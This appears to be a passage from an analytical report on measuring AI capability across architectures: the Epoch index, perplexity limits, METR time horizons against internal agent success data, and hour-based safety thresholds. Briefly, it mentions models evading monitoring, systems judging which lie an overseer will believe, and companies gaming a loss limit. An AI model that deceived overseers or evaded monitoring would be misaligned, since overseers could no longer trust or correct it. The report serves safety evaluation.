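Two other yardsticks have no human unit at all. The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI developed from the single scale of Ho and colleagues. Its formula resembles METR's, but the difficulty of each benchmark comes from the models' scores instead of human time:

log-odds of a model's score = slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty)

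The slope shows how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI has since changed the arbitrary units, which moved GPT-5's score from about 2.7 to 150.

A system like X might score 88% on one invented benchmark and 12% on another, where both have a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. The formula would then imply a capability of 160 from the first score and 120 from the second. The best single number is 140, which predicts 50% on both benchmarks. Each prediction would be wrong by 38 percentage points, and a reader who saw only the 140 could not tell.

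The choice of benchmarks can also affect how fast progress appears to be. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years in its data as over the two years before, with the change in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up later that year. Epoch AI links the change to models that reason before they answer. Lewis suspects that new benchmarks explain part of the acceleration. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and they concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since the new models may just have been much better.

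Benchmark makers design their tests around the systems they know. If a new architecture became important, new benchmarks would cover more of its strengths, and a system with that architecture could then get a higher index score without having changed.

### Perplexity

The second yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and requires no tasks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November that AI companies use it to compare their models. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with perplexity as the suggested measure.

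A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. At each point, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Testers can give it text that it has never seen and record the probability, *p*, that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a text of *n* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

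This average is also called the loss, and lower is better. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of this average. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

Prediction is equivalent to compression, because a computer can store text in less space if it can predict what comes next. Pachocki argues that AI gets most of its intelligence from this process, and that better compression is the main source of surprising new abilities. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test. Pachocki also wants companies to agree not to pass certain limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

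OpenAI tested 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on unseen material from its own code and published the results. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. An index made from benchmark scores could not easily show such a change, because the benchmarks change too, whereas the code in OpenAI's test stayed the same. However, the test set is small, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of the measurement.

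Companies can't compare their perplexity figures directly, because their models divide text into tokens differently. If one model divides a passage into 100 tokens with a log-perplexity of 0.9, and another divides it into 150 with a log-perplexity of 0.6, they predicted the passage equally well, because the total surprise is 90 for both. The second model's figure is lower only because it averages that total over more tokens. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) warns that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their perplexity look lower. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects for this by dividing each model's total surprise by the same number of tokens.

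*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity can favour the less accurate of two models, because it penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose one model answers nine of ten yes-or-no questions correctly and is always 99.9% sure, while another answers eight correctly and is always 80% sure. The first is more accurate, but the second has the better (lower) perplexity, about 1.65 compared with 2.0.

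Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss does not reflect the later reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, compared with o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

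Kaplan has two further objections. A company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining could also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity does not measure progress outside pretraining, and proposed using it with other measurements.

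Published data give some idea of how much perplexity misses. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, the Epoch index rose 52% as fast as it did for the best such models (interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold, particularly once a limit made other kinds of training the only way to improve.

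### Measuring a system that does not predict text

If two measures can rank GPT-4.5 and o3 in opposite orders, they could disagree much more about a system with another design. Perplexity may not be defined for such a system. A program that searches for solutions, such as AlexNot, assigns no probabilities to text. A robot controller might predict the next camera image, but its loss on images would not be comparable to a language model's loss on code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, raise the same problem for smaller changes when they ask what should count if a company trains a model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in missing words.

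Testers could avoid relying on tokens by asking any system to compress a text and counting the bits it used per character. This measure would work for more systems, but it wouldn't necessarily be more meaningful. A skilled engineer would probably be far worse than a language model at giving probabilities for the next few characters of a program, and could still be better at designing one. A new kind of system might be like the engineer, with a high perplexity or no perplexity score at all. A limit on models with very low perplexity would then never apply to it, however capable it became. Larsen and colleagues point out that even a language model could be extremely capable and have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, if it never wrote the letter Z.

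Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit as part of a wider agreement, because it would slow progress on the systems companies are building now. This is a reasonable use of a measure that depends on architecture, as long as the agreement also covers systems the measure can't be applied to.

The Epoch index could be applied more widely because it needs only benchmark scores. A system that never predicted text could have an index if it could read the questions and produce answers. But it's unclear how to score benchmarks the system can't attempt. According to Lewis, Epoch AI leaves out vision benchmarks for models that can't process images. Doing the same for the Tiny Recursive Model would leave little except grid puzzles, and its index would be close to that of a language model with similar puzzle scores. Giving it zero for everything else would lower its index and hide how good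 it is at puzzles. Lewis compares the choice to giving a blind person an ordinary IQ test with no assistance. A zero wouldn't measure the person's intelligence, although blindness does limit what someone can do in many settings.

Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A laboratory could measure the speedup from a system of any design by comparing how quickly its researchers work with and without the system. But X might greatly speed up a team that mostly writes new programs and do little for one that mostly repairs old ones.

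## Does the same horizon mean the same thing in real work?

Few companies have the time to compare their staff's output with and without a new system, so most people instead treat a time horizon as a forecast. If a model has a two-hour horizon, they expect it to complete about half of the two-hour jobs they give it. The scale is independent of architecture only if the same horizon supports the same forecast for any kind of system. So far, this forecast can be checked only for language models, because some companies now record how often agents succeed at their own researchers' work.

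### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers the tasks that the company's researchers give to coding agents. In October, without anyone stepping in, agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

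OpenAI described its method in an earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). The human times are estimates, unlike most of METR's. An AI classifier looks for evidence of how each task turned out and decides whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. This probably makes the agents look better, since it is easier to tell whether a program runs than whether a research plan was sound. The November comparison used an updated version of the method, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

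Finishing without help is a strict standard. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. An agent that needs one correction can still save most of a day's work. In a survey of 101 people for the November report, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The unaided rate is the right one to compare with a time horizon, because nobody steps in during METR's tests, but it understates how useful agents are to someone supervising them.

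Better agents may not explain the whole rise from 23% to 46%, because researchers also changed what they delegated. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that people were asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for more ambitious work. The share of individual users who had requested at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Asking for more ambitious work would lower the success rate and learning what agents are good at would raise it, so the net effect is unclear.

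### Turning success rates into a horizon

The two bands are enough to estimate a rough time horizon. The calculation below places each band at its geometric midpoint, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draws a METR-style curve through the two success rates.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
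| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% figures are much less reliable, because they extend the curve far below the shortest tasks in either band. But even the 50% horizon is far below METR's results. Recent models can do week-long tasks on METR's newest suite. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, that horizon is 18 times the October figure.

Task length also mattered less than the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. They succeeded at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve finished models, which the headline of Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, calls core software engineering. On the October curve, a task would have to be about 40 times longer for success to fall from 79% to 25%.

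### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that such data discredit the best-known forecasts of AI progress. Naam compares horizons at 80% success, using Epoch Capabilities Index scores converted into METR horizons for the benchmark side. For matched models, the converted horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the AI 2027 scenario, an influential forecast of very fast progress, the ratios are 111 and 114.

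Naam also estimates that the best 80% horizon of any model on 1 September was 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. For the Google data, Naam cites the company's report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). *Gemini 4 Argon* reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and adds that some parts of the work are becoming automated but people remain involved.

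Naam's 12 minutes for OpenAI is close to the 16 minutes in the table, but the choice of 80% makes a large difference. Naam says that the gap between forecasts and real work is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose slowly between June and October. The 80% horizon in the table also barely rose between March and October. The 50% horizon, however, grew 2.6 times over those seven months. It doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than the 3.6 months reported for METR's newest suite. Agents became much better at long tasks but kept failing some of the shorter ones.

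Errors in the estimated human times could exaggerate this pattern. If some tasks estimated to be short actually take people a long time, agents will seem to fail at easy work, which will make the curve look flatter and lower the 80% horizon.

### Objections to the comparison

Naam lists three objections from critics. The first is that the Epoch index may be a poor basis for estimating horizons, especially beyond the range where METR has measured both. METR's November results allow a check that doesn't use the index. For the strongest models in METR's January data, the 80% horizon was between a tenth and a quarter of the 50% horizon. Applied to a working week, those ratios give an 80% horizon of 4 to 10 hours. Naam's model-matched ratios imply 6 to 7 hours, so the index doesn't seem to have caused the gap.

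Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, but outsiders can't easily test this. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that Claude's share of the lead role in its AI research grew from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. But Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from a general request while a person supervises, which is a different measure from OpenAI's. METR's staff saw internal evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what they found informative. A lead would only answer Naam if Anthropic's agents lost less of their ability between tests and real work, not if they were just better at both.

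The third objection is that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to implement an idea that can't work. METR tries to include only tasks that a capable person could finish. The next table shows OpenAI's October figures after removing different shares of impossible tasks, assuming the share is the same at every task length.

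| Share of tasks that nobody could finish | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |

If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would be nearly three times as long, but most of a 33-fold gap would still be unexplained.

Part of the gap may also come from whose hours are being counted. METR measures how long a task takes a newcomer to the project. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the project, they would be shorter for the same task. At the ratios METR found between its contractors and its maintainers, a task that takes an insider 2.2 hours would take a newcomer 11 to 40 hours. The ratio is probably smaller on long tasks, because a newcomer who spends a week on a project gets to know it.

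Naam is right that readers should not treat hours on a benchmark as hours of real work. The number 33 is much less certain, because it depends on the success rate chosen, the share of impossible tasks and whose time is counted.

### Messy tasks

METR had found a gap of this kind before OpenAI published its data. For their original study, Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks out of 16 for messiness, meaning the features that make real work less tidy than a test. AI agents did worse on the messier tasks but were improving at a similar rate on messier and tidier ones.

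Even the messier tasks in the suite were fairly tidy. The average messiness score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The study could therefore show that messiness lowers success, but not how far success would fall on work as messy as much research. METR now warns that most jobs involve dealing with other people and can't be scored by a program.

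### When people judge the whole result

An automatic test checks only what its designer thought to check. A program can pass every test and still be hard to read, lack documentation or break something elsewhere. METR found in follow-up work that agents' performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result.

A more recent experiment suggests how large the drop is. In July, METR (2026) had agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains turned out to be noise when METR retested their final versions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but METR thought the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the best models' contributions.

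METR used the contest to try out the expenditure horizon, the budget in dollars at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones. Two experienced contestants suggested that each 1% gain in speed takes about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of human labour. The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, after METR had spent more than $10,000 on its runs.

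For comparing architectures, the expenditure horizon has a clear advantage over an ordinary time horizon because it is measured in dollars and would show differences in cost. A time horizon doesn't fully specify how much computing a system may use, so a new design that cost a hundred times as much per task could get the same horizon as a cheap one. But the expenditure horizon works only where progress has a numerical score, so it can't measure work that depends on judgment.

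### Tasks that need judgment

METR added some judgment tasks to its November update, as Kinniment and colleagues looked for abilities that matter in AI research. The models produced no useful evaluation designs and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Scoring an argument presumably takes a person minutes or hours, so the same generation of models can do poorly on a short task and still finish programming work that would take a person a week.

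Models are improving at designing evaluations. METR's reviewers rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier clearly below it. Faisal, however, writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. The two accounts are hard to reconcile completely, but the best designs seem nearly good enough for METR to use.

METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A program can score thousands of coding runs overnight, but a person has to read each proposed evaluation, and experts may disagree about it. A scale built mainly from automatic scores therefore still won't measure some of the judgment that real work requires. For language models, testers can at least use data like OpenAI's to estimate how much is missing.

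### A new system with better judgment

The correction learned from language models could badly mislead testers about another architecture. For example, a research project may require an agent to choose an experiment, then write and run the code for it. A program can check the code within minutes, but the researchers may not know for months whether the experiment was worth doing.

In this invented example, a project succeeds only if the AI gets the code right and chooses a worthwhile experiment. A language model gets 80% of the code right but chooses well only 25% of the time. A new system gets 40% of the code right and chooses well 75% of the time.

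| System | Code works | Good choice | Project succeeds, one attempt at the code | Project succeeds, up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 80% | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| New system | 40% | 75% | 30% | 59% |
| New system chooses, language model codes | 80% | 75% | 60% | 74% |

The new system would complete more projects than the language model, but METR's suite would give it a shorter horizon because the suite mostly tests the coding stage. With the usual slope of 0.6, the difference between success rates of 80% and 40% corresponds to a factor of about eight in task length. If the language model had a horizon of 40 hours, the new system would have one of five hours. Dividing that by 18, the ratio from OpenAI's data, would predict that the new system could do about half of the 17-minute jobs in a real laboratory.

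Its advantage grows with more attempts, because the checker shows when the code has failed and the system can try again, while the language model gets no such signal when it chooses a poor experiment. The last column assumes that attempts are independent, which is generous, since today's models often fail the same task every time. But weakness at checkable work is generally easier to fix than weak judgment, and here a developer could fix it by having a language model do the coding.

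The horizon would understate the system's danger for the same reason. Deciding which lie an overseer will believe, or which line of weapons research is promising, takes judgment that METR's suite hardly tests. Evaluators who measured a five-hour horizon might apply the safeguards they use for a language model with that horizon. They would also need to consider what the system could do as the planner for a team of stronger programmers.

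### A new system that is better at tests

The opposite case is also plausible, because developers already train models heavily on work that a program can score. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress on tasks whose answers are harder to verify may not have sped up as much. An architecture that learned far more efficiently from automatic scores could concentrate progress much more heavily in tasks that a program can score.

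Suppose such a system gets 99% of the code right but chooses a worthwhile experiment only 5% of the time. It would complete about 5% of the projects on the first attempt, a quarter of the language model's rate. Its horizon would be about 40 times as long as the language model's, or roughly 1,600 hours, though measuring it would require a suite with tasks of that length. The system would be very poor at running research alone, but it could be an excellent programmer under a good human lead.

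Its horizon would not necessarily overstate its danger, because some harmful work gives immediate feedback. An attacker trying to break into a computer learns at once whether the attempt worked, so a system with poor judgment could keep trying. The horizon might therefore be about right for hacking even if it is far too high for open-ended research.

### Safety thresholds stated in hours

Companies sometimes state milestones in human time. OpenAI says it reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October, agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Both can be true because OpenAI's definition allows human direction and sets no success rate. A milestone stated in human time can leave unspecified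 how often the system succeeds and how much help it gets.

A stricter version might require extra safeguards once a model's 50% horizon reaches 40 hours on a named suite. Even for language models, this threshold would be imprecise. ErnestScribbler found a factor of 2.3 for systematic errors in human times, so a measured 40 hours could really be anything from 17 to 92. A company could allow for this by applying the safeguards at a measured 17 hours. Records like OpenAI's would also give it some idea of what models near the threshold do in practice.

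With a new architecture, no such margin would be safe. The system with good judgment and a five-hour horizon would fall below even the 17-hour threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to include that system would also include language models that nobody considers dangerous. Under a more sensible rule, reaching the threshold would trigger the safeguards, but staying below it wouldn't exempt a system of unfamiliar design. Testers would have to examine that system directly for dangerous abilities.

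Another option is to base the threshold on a system's effects. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes one that Anthropic adopted in July. The company meets this threshold when it observes or expects overall AI capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's contribution is a plausible cause. The rule doesn't refer to task length, and it would apply equally to a laboratory whose research assistant was not a language model.

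Measuring acceleration has its own problems. Anthropic says it may imminently meet the threshold, while Cotra reads METR's assessment as saying it already has. METR put the acceleration at Anthropic at 1.9 times the historical rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but it measured this on clearly defined tasks. If a new architecture first sped up the choice of research directions, such a measure might not show the change until the research produced better models. METR describes acceleration in capabilities as a lagging measure for this reason.

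A trial on real work could give an earlier warning. Before using a new system widely, a company could test it on a few hundred past tasks from its own records, including some that depended on judgment. Experienced staff would assess the results without knowing which system produced them. With 100 tasks of similar length and a true success rate of 50%, the measured rate would usually be within ten percentage points of the true one. This is precise enough to show that a system expected to manage only 17-minute jobs can do about half of the four-hour ones. The testers would need to use the stricter safeguards during the trial, since they would not yet know whether the system required them.
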